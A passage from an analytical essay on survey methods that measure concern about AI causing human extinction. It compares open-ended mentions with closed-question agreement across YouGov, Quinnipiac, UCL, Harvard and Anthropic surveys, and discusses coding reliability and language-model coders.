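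AI is the exception. After the correction, people were nearly three times as likely to pick it from a list as to come up with it themselves. The true ratio may be higher, since scaling by two-thirds assumes that people would drop one of their three answers at random. They would more likely drop the last and least obvious answer, which must often have been AI.

Elsey and Moss offer two possible reasons: people may not think of AI but find it plausible when they see it listed, or they may think of it but worry about looking silly. Responses to YouGov's other options support the first explanation, at least in part. In January 2022, 23% of Britons picked "an extreme seismic event", such as a volcano or tsunami, and 16% picked the bees dying out. In the open-ended survey, only 10% named a natural disaster of any kind, and Elsey and Moss had no category for bees. Embarrassment is unlikely to have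 stopped people from mentioning volcanoes. People seem more likely to choose any cause that doesn't readily come to mind when it is on a list.

Timing probably contributed too. YouGov ran its 2023 poll just after the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had made headlines with a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elsey and Moss ran theirs over a year later. In January 2022, only 7% of Britons chose AI, although it was on the list and an earlier question in the same survey had given it as an example, so a prompt doesn't do much when the risk isn't in the news. The share choosing nuclear war also responded to events, rising from 43% in that survey to 55% in 2023, after Russia had invaded Ukraine.

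The number of answers a pollster allows can also change the result, because people who can choose only one cause will leave out a less obvious danger if they think nuclear war is more likely. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to choose the single most likely cause of extinction from a list, and 4% chose AI while 42% chose nuclear war. In the same month, 12% of the Observatory's respondents named AI among their three causes, even though they weren't shown a list.

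None of the British figures is recent. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI. A new open-ended survey would probably find well over 9%.

### Whether "aware" is the right word

The Observatory labels people who don't list AI as unaware of the risk. But a person could have read several books on the subject and still list only nuclear war, climate change and an engineered pandemic.

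A reader raised this objection to the 24% result. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that it would make little difference, because most people find human extinction almost absurd and very few have three other serious candidates in mind. The British survey is evidence against that reply, because nine in ten respondents named three causes, and they could name a cause without taking it seriously.

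AI's rank among other threats makes the problem worse. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about each of nine possible causes of extinction, and AI came fifth. The share who were at least somewhat concerned was 66% for both nuclear weapons and world war, 53% for a pandemic and 52% for climate change. Many people will leave a fifth-placed threat out of their top three even if they know about it well. That month, the Observatory's rule classed 88% of its respondents as unaware.

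The Observatory has itself given a different account of what these people think. In a discussion below *Paper Summary*, a reader argued that most people already know the idea of a robot takeover, and later mentioned films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. The Observatory answered that more than 90% of respondents listed no such thing, so they must either think a takeover unlikely or expect it to be more than a century away. Under either explanation, these people are aware of the idea but don't expect it to come true soon.

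YouGov's British polling suggests that more people were familiar with the idea that AI could cause human extinction than would list it as a cause. In 2023, YouGov reported that the first thoughts of 17% of Britons about AI concerned its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. A year later, 9% listed AI as a cause of extinction. The comparison is loose, since YouGov may have offered answers to choose from, but awareness was very probably higher than 9%. One commenter on the 24% result went further, arguing that if a quarter of Americans place AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, the work of making people aware of it is nearly done.

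The label can also include answers that don't reflect the usual argument for existential risk from AI, which is that systems more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with ours, and that we might be unable to stop them. Someone who writes "robots" may be thinking of a film and have never heard that argument, and someone who writes "computers" may mean a software fault that launches nuclear missiles. The Observatory leaves out people who write "technology", though some of them surely mean AI. A breakdown of how many people used each word would show how much these choices affect the result.

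People can list AI as a possible cause of extinction without expecting it to kill everyone. When YouGov asked Britons in January 2022 how long humanity would last, 3% said less than 100 years, and 57% thought an extinction event in their lifetime was very unlikely.

The Existential Risk Observatory has a reasonable argument for asking people to list causes of extinction instead of estimating a probability. It says that many people who were asked for a probability gave a number, sometimes a high one, even when they did not see AI as an existential risk. Naming AI unprompted also takes more thought than giving a percentage for a danger the pollster has already named. In the Observatory's first experiment, before participants had read anything, they put the chance of extinction from AI at 13.5% on average, but fewer than one in ten had listed AI as a cause.

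The simplest fix is to describe the 34% as the share of respondents who named AI among three likely causes of extinction. To measure awareness, the Observatory could describe the argument in a sentence at the end of the survey and ask a closed-ended question about whether people had heard it before. Some would claim to know it when they didn't, but the answers would separate people who have never heard the argument from those who know it and worry more about nuclear war.

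## Sorting free-text answers into categories

To count mentions of extinction, someone first has to read the answers and decide which ones qualify. In the UCL survey of AI researchers, the team's decisions put the share most worried about existential risk at about 3%. Grouping the codes differently could have put it as high as 12%.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected 43,325 articles on AI that had appeared on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed 99,516 of the articles' 165,226 authors, chosen at random, to take part in a survey. The survey was in English and ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and respondents were not paid. The paper came out in March 2026, 20 months later.

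The paper's response rate of 7.6% is the share of invited people who started the survey. About 5.3% finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. Of these, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (Karanam's version, quoted earlier, leaves out "one thing".) O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that the people who replied may not represent the field. Researchers who fear extinction might have been especially keen to answer or especially tired of surveys, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

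### Drafting and defining the codes

Researchers usually start coding by reading a sample of the answers and listing the themes. At UCL, one researcher read 10% of the answers and drafted 65 codes under 35 broader headings. The team discussed and revised the list, then coded all the answers. The final codebook had 51 codes, including one for answers that didn't address the question and one for answers that fit nowhere else.

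Starting from the answers makes researchers less likely to find only the themes they expected. But a tenth of the answers is about 370, and at the final rates it would have included about 13 answers on existential risk and four on disempowerment. The team therefore had few examples at first for deciding how to separate the rare codes.

Each code needs a definition, and preferably rules for what to include and exclude. UCL's existential-risk code covered the fear "that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm", which is broader than extinction. Rethink Priorities wrote more detailed rules for its British survey on causes of extinction. Its pandemic code, for example, included people who wrote only "diseases" but excluded cancer and obesity.

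Coding rules matter most for answers near the boundary between categories. One UCL respondent was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit. The team coded this answer as malicious use. Anyone searching the answers for "rogue" would have counted it as a worry about existential risk. Another respondent feared that AI's carbon footprint would worsen global warming until society failed. The team coded this as environment, although the collapse of society would be catastrophic and irreversible. That choice is defensible because the existential-risk code was for harm from *advanced* AI, but another coder might have used both codes.

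UCL's coders could give each answer up to three codes. The published percentages add up to about 137%, so they must be shares of answers, since shares of all the codes assigned would add up to 100%. The average answer therefore had about 1.4 codes. Existential risk was coded in 3.4% of answers, which is 2.5% of all the codes assigned.

Answers could receive more than one code, so the 3.4% is the share that touched on existential risk at all. An answer that named both job loss and a rogue AI would have counted under both themes. This makes a common description of the result, that 3% of researchers were most worried about existential risk, slightly inaccurate. O'Donovan and colleagues describe it this way. If each answer had received only one code, coders would have had to choose between the two themes, and the figure could not have been higher.

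### Measuring whether coders agree

Two coders can sort the same answers independently to check that a code means the same thing to different people. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers they code the same way. This share is misleading for rare codes, because two coders who almost never use a code will agree nearly all the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of answers on which the coders agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the code. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers commonly treat values above about 0.8 as strong.

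Suppose two coders read the same 1,000 answers and each marks 30 as mentions of extinction, but they have only 15 of those answers in common. They agree on 970 of the 1,000, or 97%. By chance they would agree on 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.942, or 94.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.970 − 0.942)/(1 − 0.942), or about 0.48. Each coder missed half of the answers that the other counted, despite the 97% agreement.

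The same thing happens in real data. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, independently coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The three coders agreed on more than 85% of the labels in these studies, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of coders, was below 0.45.

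When an answer can have several codes, researchers can treat each combination of an answer and a code as a separate yes-or-no decision, as *Credibility Matters* (2026) did with 36 themes in interviews about cryptocurrency influencers. For UCL's 51 codes and 3,718 answers, that would be about 190,000 decisions, of which only about 126 put an answer under existential risk. An overall agreement figure would therefore show almost nothing about agreement on that code, so readers interested in extinction need the figure for that code alone.

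After measuring agreement, the coders settle their disagreements by discussion or by asking a third person. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), a study of why Germans take part in surveys, used 5,072 answers that two researchers had coded independently. Their kappa was 0.91, and a more senior expert resolved the remaining disagreements. The published kappa should be calculated before disagreements are resolved, because agreement is perfect once they have all been settled.

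Disagreements between coders can also show where a codebook is vague. For one of the 14 studies, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases, then coded the same texts again. Agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of the increase may have come from seeing the texts a second time, but the language models in the study, which keep no memory between runs, mostly improved too.

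O'Donovan and colleagues report no measure of agreement between coders for the UCL survey. Karanam, the primary coder, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the codes. The coding may still be sound, since one careful coder can be more consistent than two hurried ones, but readers can't tell whether a second coder would have found 2% or 5%. Sampling error for the 3.4% figure is about 0.6 percentage points either way, so differences between coders could easily affect the result more.

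### How splitting a theme shrinks it

When researchers divide a theme into more codes, fewer answers fall under each one. UCL, for example, used at least five codes for answers that might concern advanced AI escaping human control.

| Code | Share of answers | Running total, at most | What the team's sample answer was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 3.4% | Rogue AI taking over and human extinction |
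| Alignment and control | 4.0% | 7.4% | Using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with our interests |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | 9.4% | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as "the most interesting one" |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% | 11.0% | AGI approaching before we are ready in terms of safety |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | 12.0% | Humans eventually losing power as AI becomes more capable |

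The combined share for "unspecified safety" and the four codes discussed earlier is between 4.0% and 12.0%, depending on how much the codes overlap.

Another group of codes suggests how much overlap to expect. The shares for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, but O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of these codes. The same proportion of overlap would reduce 12.0% to about 11%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because alignment and extinction are parts of one argument, and a person who writes about one has a reason to mention the other.

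There is a good case for counting the five together. Many answers about alignment describe possible causes of extinction or a takeover, and permanent disempowerment is an existential risk by definition. O'Donovan and colleagues also discuss existential risk and alignment together, reporting that 5% of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable worried about them, compared with 1% of those who did not. Anthropic used one broad category, so its 6.7% is more comparable to UCL's combined figure than to the 3.4%.

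However, it would be wrong to report that 12% of AI researchers named extinction, because some of the sample answers included in the combined figure may not be about extinction. A researcher who worries about unaligned AI making high-stakes decisions may be thinking of courts or hospitals. The answer about AGI being interesting barely expresses a worry. UCL's disempowerment code also covered people losing a sense of meaning because of automation, which need not be an existential risk.

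Anyone who combines these codes should also combine the others, or the comparison will be unfair in the opposite direction. The next table shows one way to do this, and each total is again a maximum.

| Broader theme | UCL codes | Largest single code | Combined, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or careless use | Malicious use, misuse, overuse, uncritical use | 10.6% | 26.8% |
| Unreliable information | Misinformation, manipulation, low-quality content, AI content that looks human | 8.8% | 12.5% |
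| Advanced AI out of control | The five codes in the previous table | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Hype and misunderstanding | Public understanding, hype, attributing human traits to AI | 5.4% | 11.0% |
| Corporate power | Power concentration, profit motives, tech companies | 3.9% | 9.2% |

Existential risk is 16th in the team's published list, but in this table the broader theme that includes it is roughly level with unreliable information and ahead of corporate power. Harmful or careless use is still far ahead, so researchers worry most about what people do with AI under either grouping. Whether existential risk is a minor theme depends on how the codes are combined. O'Donovan and colleagues added up the codes for use but not those for advanced AI, and a consistent rule would have made the contrast smaller.

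The best available figure for the share of researchers who named a catastrophe is 3.4%. Someone who writes that researchers aren't worried about controlling advanced AI needs to use the combined figure, which is up to three and a half times as large.

### Errors in rare codes

Even a good coder misses some answers that belong under a code and adds some that don't. These errors often roughly cancel out for a common theme, but when a theme is rare, nearly all the answers are about other things, and wrongly adding even a small share of them can outnumber the ones that belong.

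Suppose that 30 of 1,000 people (3%) mention extinction, and a coder correctly tags 90% of these answers but wrongly tags 2% of the others. The coder tags 27 of the 30 answers that mention extinction and about 19 of the 970 that don't. The reported figure is 4.6%, about one and a half times the true figure, and roughly two in five of the tagged answers don't mention extinction.

The general formula is m = rt + f(1 − t), where m is the measured share, t is the true share, r is the share of true mentions that the coder catches, and f is the share of other answers that the coder wrongly tags. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues use it in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) to estimate how often people on Pinterest see content that breaks the rules. If one view in 1,000 is of such content and the labeling system wrongly flags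 one in 1,000 of the other views, about half of its flags are mistakes.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can calculate the true share, t = (m − f)/(r − f). The next table does this for two of UCL's published figures, using invented error rates because nobody has measured the real ones.

| True mentions caught | Other answers wrongly tagged | True share if the count is 3.4% (existential risk) | True share if the count is 10.6% (malicious use) |
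|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 1.6% | 9.8% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 11.3% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 11.7% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 4.7% | 15.0% |

The highest estimate for existential risk is about three times the lowest, but for malicious use the ratio is only about one and a half. Malicious use is well ahead in every row.

The error rates in the first row probably don't describe the UCL survey. Answers in that survey received an average of 1.4 codes each, from a list of 51. If coders had wrongly applied each code to 2% of answers, about one of those 1.4 codes would have been wrong. The average rate of wrong codes must have been much lower than 2%, and missed mentions may have been the larger problem. Rates like those in the first row are more plausible when a classifier checks every interview separately for each of a dozen themes.

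Wrong tags are also unlikely to be random. Dobi and colleagues find that content wrongly flagged as breaking the rules is rarely harmless and usually comes close to breaking them. Similarly, answers wrongly tagged as extinction would mostly be ones like "AI getting out of hand". A count inflated by such answers would still reflect a real worry, though a vaguer one than the label "extinction" suggests.

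Errors also affect trends. If true mentions doubled from 3% to 6%, the coder in the first example would report a rise from 4.6% to 7.3%, an increase of about 57%.

The standard remedy is to have people carefully code a random sample of the answers and use it to correct the full count. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that such methods rely on how researchers drew the sample, so they need no assumptions about the classifier's errors. For rare categories, though, the sample must be large. If 3% of people mention extinction, researchers would have to code about 1,000 answers by hand to find 30 examples. A check of 100 answers would turn up about three, and even if the classifier had tagged all 100 correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

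### People, topic models and language models

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL first tried BERTopic, a topic model (software that groups texts by similar language without a list of codes). They found it unhelpful and coded the answers by hand. Karanam explains that hand coding captured the full range of issues better, and that researchers who know the debates can notice distinctions a topic model might miss. Short answers about rare themes are hard for such software to sort. It could easily group the respondent who wasn't worried about rogue AI with the one who was.

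Language models are more suitable because they can follow a codebook. Claude classified all of Anthropic's interviews, far more than a small team could read closely. Rethink Priorities had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini assign a category to each answer, rate how well it fit, and check the assignment separately. People then reviewed the results. Their review should have caught obvious mistakes, but people who see a suggested category may accept it when they would have chosen another one themselves.

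Von der Heyde and colleagues tested how well such models code survey answers. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the 5,072 German answers and a list of 22 codes, then compared its choices with those of human coders. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's codes that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Averaged across the codes, GPT-4o scored 0.71 when the instructions included one example for each code. After further training on 4,048 of the hand-coded answers, it scored 0.87 on the rest.

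Scores varied widely between codes. The models scored around 0.9 on some of the most common reasons, such as interest and payment, but tended to do worse on rarer ones. They did very badly on catch-all codes such as "other" unless they had the extra training. Extinction would be a rare code in most surveys about AI, so models may do worse on it too. But the models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. "AI will kill us all" is also easier to recognize than some subtle reason for answering surveys.

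More recent models do about as well as people. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 language models the codebooks they had used themselves. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, they agreed with each other at 0.61 on average, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, the coders averaged 0.28, and the models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. The models tended to disagree on the same texts as people did, which suggests that unclear texts and rules caused many of the disagreements.

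The human standard in this test was fairly low because the three coders deliberately did not train together or discuss difficult cases. The test also used political documents and speeches, not survey answers. The results show that a current model can replace an untrained but attentive coder, which is a lower standard than matching the pair in Germany who reached 0.91.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested how well a language model applied a single yes-or-no code to survey-style answers. On 100 answers drawn at random, the model's kappa with two human raters was 0.71 and 0.66, compared with 0.80 between the two people. The 95% ranges for the model both started at 0.39, so 100 answers were too few to show whether it was nearly as good as a person or much worse. Across all 200 answers in the test, the model's kappa was higher, at 0.91 and 0.80, but the researchers had chosen the other 100 using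 a language model's labels, which can inflate agreement.

Drafting the codes is harder to judge because there is no single correct list. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and human coders each create codes for 903 answers from doctoral students in Europe. On a scale where 0 is the similarity expected by chance and 1 is identical, the model's and the humans' groupings of the answers scored 0.61 on average. Scores ranged from 0.35 for a question about money to 0.85 for one that asked if there was anything else to add. Only one person coded each question, so we don't know whether two people would have agreed more closely. Differences at this stage could decide whether a rare theme like extinction gets its own code or is counted under "loss of control".

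Some researchers compare language models with one another instead of with people. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models coded 756 student answers and chose identical sets of codes for 58.9% of them. As the paper notes, such agreement shows reliability, not validity. For example, three models could all make the same mistake of coding "AI is moving too fast" as a fear of extinction.

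Anthropic's article on the interviews gives no error rate for the existential-risk category and leaves the details of its methods to an appendix. For a separate study of Claude conversations from April 2025, Anthropic refined its definitions until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. That is a sensible overall check, but it would be far too weak for a rare category. If 7% of people raise existential risk, a classifier that never used the category would still match the correct labels 93% of the time.

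For a new survey, the best approach is probably to have a current language model code every answer, and have two people independently code a large random sample plus every answer the model placed under extinction or a closely related code. This would keep the amount of hand coding manageable, and the random sample would show how many mentions the model missed.

### What a published count should come with

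Readers should ask for the codebook, sample answers, agreement figures and the number of answers the percentages are based on. Nakamura and colleagues recommend publishing the codebook, along with agreement figures from a random sample of the texts. O'Donovan and colleagues published definitions, a sample answer for each theme and the number of answers, which is more than many surveys provide, but they didn't publish agreement figures. Borderline sample answers are the most useful. "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" would count as a mention of extinction under any codebook, so it doesn't show how the team handled unclear cases.

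As with Pew's survey, the percentages depend partly on how the team treated blanks and non-answers. The UCL team left out blank answers but kept people who wrote "No" or said that nothing worried them. If it had counted the 542 people who left the question blank, existential risk's share would have been 3.0% instead of 3.4%. The choice hardly matters here, but it would if half the respondents had skipped the question.

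Researchers who use narrow codes should also publish the share of answers with at least one code from each broader theme. The UCL team could calculate this for its five codes on advanced AI in minutes, replacing "at most 12.0%" with an exact figure.

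## Comparing mentions with agreement in closed questions

Comparing even a careful count of mentions with the wrong poll gives a misleading gap between mentions and agreement. Since 2023, pollsters have asked Americans in several ways about the idea that AI could end humanity, and the share who endorse it has ranged from 27% to 73%. The highest figure, from the Quinnipiac University Poll, is 66 points above the 6.7% of Claude users who raised existential risk. When the questions and samples match more closely, the gap is about 35 points, and some everyday worries show gaps at least as large.

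### What pollsters have asked since 2023

YouGov has the longest series. It asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In early April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. An earlier question in that poll had mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have skewed the answers. A few days later, YouGov therefore asked another 1,000 people without that earlier question, and added the option to answer that AI could not possibly end the human race. Only 10% chose that option, and 46% were again concerned.

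That is reassuring, but YouGov made several changes at once, and the changes may have canceled each other out. For example, dropping the alarming question should have lowered concern, but asking first about the end of humanity from any cause may have raised it.

YouGov (2025) found that 37% were concerned in March 2025 and 43% in June. YouGov (2026) found 45% among 1,099 adult citizens surveyed between March 31 and April 2, 2026. Each of the recent surveys has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the series up to spring 2026 shows little change apart from a dip in early 2025.

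YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. About a quarter of American adults call themselves liberal, so a 19-point rise among them would lift the national figure from 46% to about 50% if everyone else answered as in 2023. That figure would be a few points higher if moderates had also become more worried.

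Other pollsters asked about the subject that month, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The share was 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Donald Trump's voters. Of all respondents, 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out, and 22% saw a very small risk or none.

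Some polls ask about policy. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures have signed it. When Rethink Priorities asked American adults about the statement that year, 59% agreed with it.

| Poll | What people judged | Kind of judgment | Result |
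|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI causing the end of the human race | Concern | 46% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | The same | Likelihood | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Priority | 59% |
| YouGov, March 2025 | AI causing the end of the human race | Concern | 37% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | The same | Concern | 43% |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | The same | Concern | 45% |
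| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity going extinct because of AI | Likelihood | 27% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI causing the end of the human race | Concern | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| Politico, September 2026, in Landymore | Advanced AI destroying humanity | Likelihood | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI systems threatening human survival | Concern about a possibility | 73% |

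### Concern, likelihood, possibility and priority

In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 46% of respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race, and almost as many (44%) thought it likely. Concern and perceived likelihood can differ more than this. In the same poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, but only 42% were concerned about one.

In the polls compared earlier, 73% told the Quinnipiac University Poll they were concerned, and 27% told The Argument that extinction was likely. Part of that gap probably comes from differences in the pollsters' wording, samples and dates, because YouGov's and The Argument's results for AI differ by 17 points even though both polls asked about likelihood.

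The word "could" in Quinnipiac's wording also makes agreement easier, because someone can be concerned about what AI could do and still be sure that people will deal with the threat. Other polls ask about possibility more directly. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence ending all human life* (2026) asked Britons on September 10 whether this was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". People who put the chance at 2% and people who put it at 60% might both reasonably call it realistic.

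Politico's "moderate" chance is just as vague, and some news outlets described the result in more emotional terms than the question used. The Express Tribune ran an Anadolu news agency report under a fairly accurate headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). On the same day, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), which probably refers to the same poll, and two days later Landymore's headline described the majority as "terrified". An estimate of a chance doesn't measure fear, though people who see a moderate chance of something terrible may well be afraid of it.

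Calling something a priority can mean that it is one of many important causes or that it ranks above others. The Center for AI Safety's statement does not make people choose between causes, so a person can agree with it and also want governments to prioritize pandemics, poverty and cancer. The Argument did make voters choose, by asking for their top two issues.

Some polls about harm from AI shouldn't be listed with polls on extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but an AI agent emptying someone's bank account would count as harm.

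The answer options matter as well as the question. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In a recent Pew survey, 37% did so, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

"Not sure" answers similarly lower the share of respondents counted as concerned in polls about extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 18% chose "not sure", compared with about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents who gave no opinion on the threat to survival. Among people who took a position, concern was about 54% in YouGov's survey and 74% in Quinnipiac's, which reduces the difference from 28 points to 20. The later date of Quinnipiac's poll probably accounts for some of the remaining difference.

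Naming AI may have little effect on how many people say they are concerned about extinction. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, and 41% were concerned. When it asked about AI, at most a few weeks later, 45% were concerned, a difference within the margin of error. But naming a more familiar danger can have a large effect. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race before the survey had named any cause, while 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it.

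### Four conditions for a fair comparison

To compare unprompted mentions with an agreement rate, researchers should keep four things the same.

The open and closed questions should go to the same people, or to random samples of the same group. Attitudes to extinction differ so much between groups that a change of sample alone can create a large gap between the results. In April 2023, 60% of Americans under 30 told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and older.

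The dates should match too, because news can change the answers within weeks. A report that compares a poll from September 2026 with open-ended answers from 2024 or 2025 should warn readers about the gap.

Both questions should also cover the same outcome and call for the same kind of judgment. "What worries you about AI?" is best compared with a closed question about concern. The outcome is harder to match. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so, so many of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may have had human attackers in mind. Most coders would put an open-ended answer about such attackers under "misuse", and a count of extinction mentions would miss it.

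Finally, the percentages need the same base, so Pew's open-ended results have to be converted to shares of all adults first.

A split-ballot experiment could meet all four conditions. Half the sample would say in their own words what worried them about AI, and the other half would say how concerned they were about human extinction. Asking one sample both questions also works, provided the open-ended question comes first.

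### Harvard students

One survey asked the same people both open and closed questions. In April 2024, a group of students sent a questionnaire on AI to all Harvard undergraduates and received 326 responses. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, removed 53 people who had failed an attention check that told everyone to choose the second option.

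Of the 273 students who remained, about 40% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. The questionnaire later included an optional question, "What are your biggest concerns about generative AI in the future?" The team sorted the answers by hand and published the number in each category.

| Category | Answers | Share of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 44 | 33% |
| Overreliance | 17 | 13% |
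| Misinformation | 16 | 12% |
| Bad actors or misuse | 13 | 10% |
| Inequality | 11 | 8% |
| Extinction | 9 | 7% |
| Bias | 3 | 2% |
| Miscellaneous | 21 | 16% |

The 9 for extinction is a count of answers, not a percentage. The categories add up to 134, so if each answer went into only one category, 6.7% of the answers were about extinction. About half of the students gave no answer, and 9 is 3.3% of all 273 students. If everyone had answered, the share mentioning extinction would probably have been between these two figures. Students with strong worries had more reason to answer, but some who skipped the question may just have been in a hurry.

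Treating the 134 answers as a random sample gives a 95% range of about 4% to 12% for mentions of extinction. The range for the 40% figure is about 34% to 46%. The two ranges are at least 22 points apart, so chance in sampling can't explain the gap.

The mentions weren't fully unprompted, because the last multiple-choice question, shortly before the free-text ones, was the statement about extinction. If that reminder had any effect, it probably raised the number of mentions, so the gap would have been wider without it.

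The two questions were also about different things, one about AI and the other about generative AI, which the survey had described as chatbots and generators of images and music. A student who feared a future superintelligence might not have thought of it as generative AI. Students could also agree that the world should reduce a risk without counting it among their biggest concerns. A question about how concerned they were about extinction would have been a better match, but Hirabayashi and colleagues didn't ask one.

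Two of the four authors belonged to an AI safety student group. Computer science students were overrepresented among respondents, and students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree with the statement, so the 40% agreement rate may be too high for Harvard as a whole. This matters less for the gap between mentions and agreement, because the same group of students answered both questions.

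### Claude users and the American public

For the first survey in its Anthropic Public Record series on attitudes to AI, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. The survey ran from November 1 to December 11, 2025, almost exactly when Claude interviewed its users. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Sixty-four percent were at least "somewhat worried" about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation.

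One of the harms was AI "going rogue". Anthropic's article on the results gives no percentage for it, but two other statements put the share worried about it between 25% and 50%. Each of the 20 harms worried at least a quarter of respondents, and only three worried a majority, which must be the three above (criminal use, surveillance and terrorism).

The share of Claude users who raised existential risk, 6.7%, is about 18 to 43 points lower than agreement in the closed questions. Both percentages cover everyone who took part, and the dates match. The subjects overlap, although an AI could go rogue without threatening humanity. Anthropic's existential-risk code for the interviews was also fairly broad.

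The populations are very different, and it isn't obvious how that affects the comparison. Among Americans who used AI every day at work, 54% were worried about job loss and 46% about dependency, compared with 70% and 62% of those who never used it at work. People who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the public about every harm listed. If Claude users resemble them, the share worried about AI going rogue would have been lower than the 25% to 50% range. Scaling that range down in line with worries about job loss and dependency gives about 21% to 41%, which makes the gap 14 to 35 points.

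In April 2023, however, YouGov found the reverse for extinction. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Early chatbot users were probably younger than average, and young people were more concerned anyway. The newer survey is a better guide to Claude users in 2025, but I would not rely much on the adjustment. Anthropic could settle this by giving its users the same list of 20 harms.

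### AI researchers

The gap is also large among experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Less than a year later, 3.4% of the answers in UCL's survey of AI researchers mentioned existential risk, or at most 12.0% if we combine the five codes that might concern advanced AI escaping human control.

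The gap is therefore between 26 and 48 points, depending on which pair of figures is used. The lower figure is fairer because it uses the broader group of codes. The closed-ended questions covered outcomes besides literal extinction, so that group matches them better than the narrow one, even though it includes some answers that have little to do with catastrophe.

The main problem with this pair is that the two results measure different kinds of judgment. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% counts toward the 38% to 51%, even though they think extinction is unlikely. UCL asked people for the one thing that worried them most. Someone could consistently give extinction a 10% chance and name misinformation, which is already happening. The 10% threshold is also arbitrary, and a higher one would shrink the gap even if the researchers' answers stayed the same.

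The surveys also sampled different populations. UCL wrote to people who had posted papers on arXiv, which accepts work from far more researchers than the leading venues do. In both surveys, most people invited did not take part. People interested in the long-term future may have been more willing to answer a long list of forecasting questions than a survey about their worries.

### How much of the gap is left

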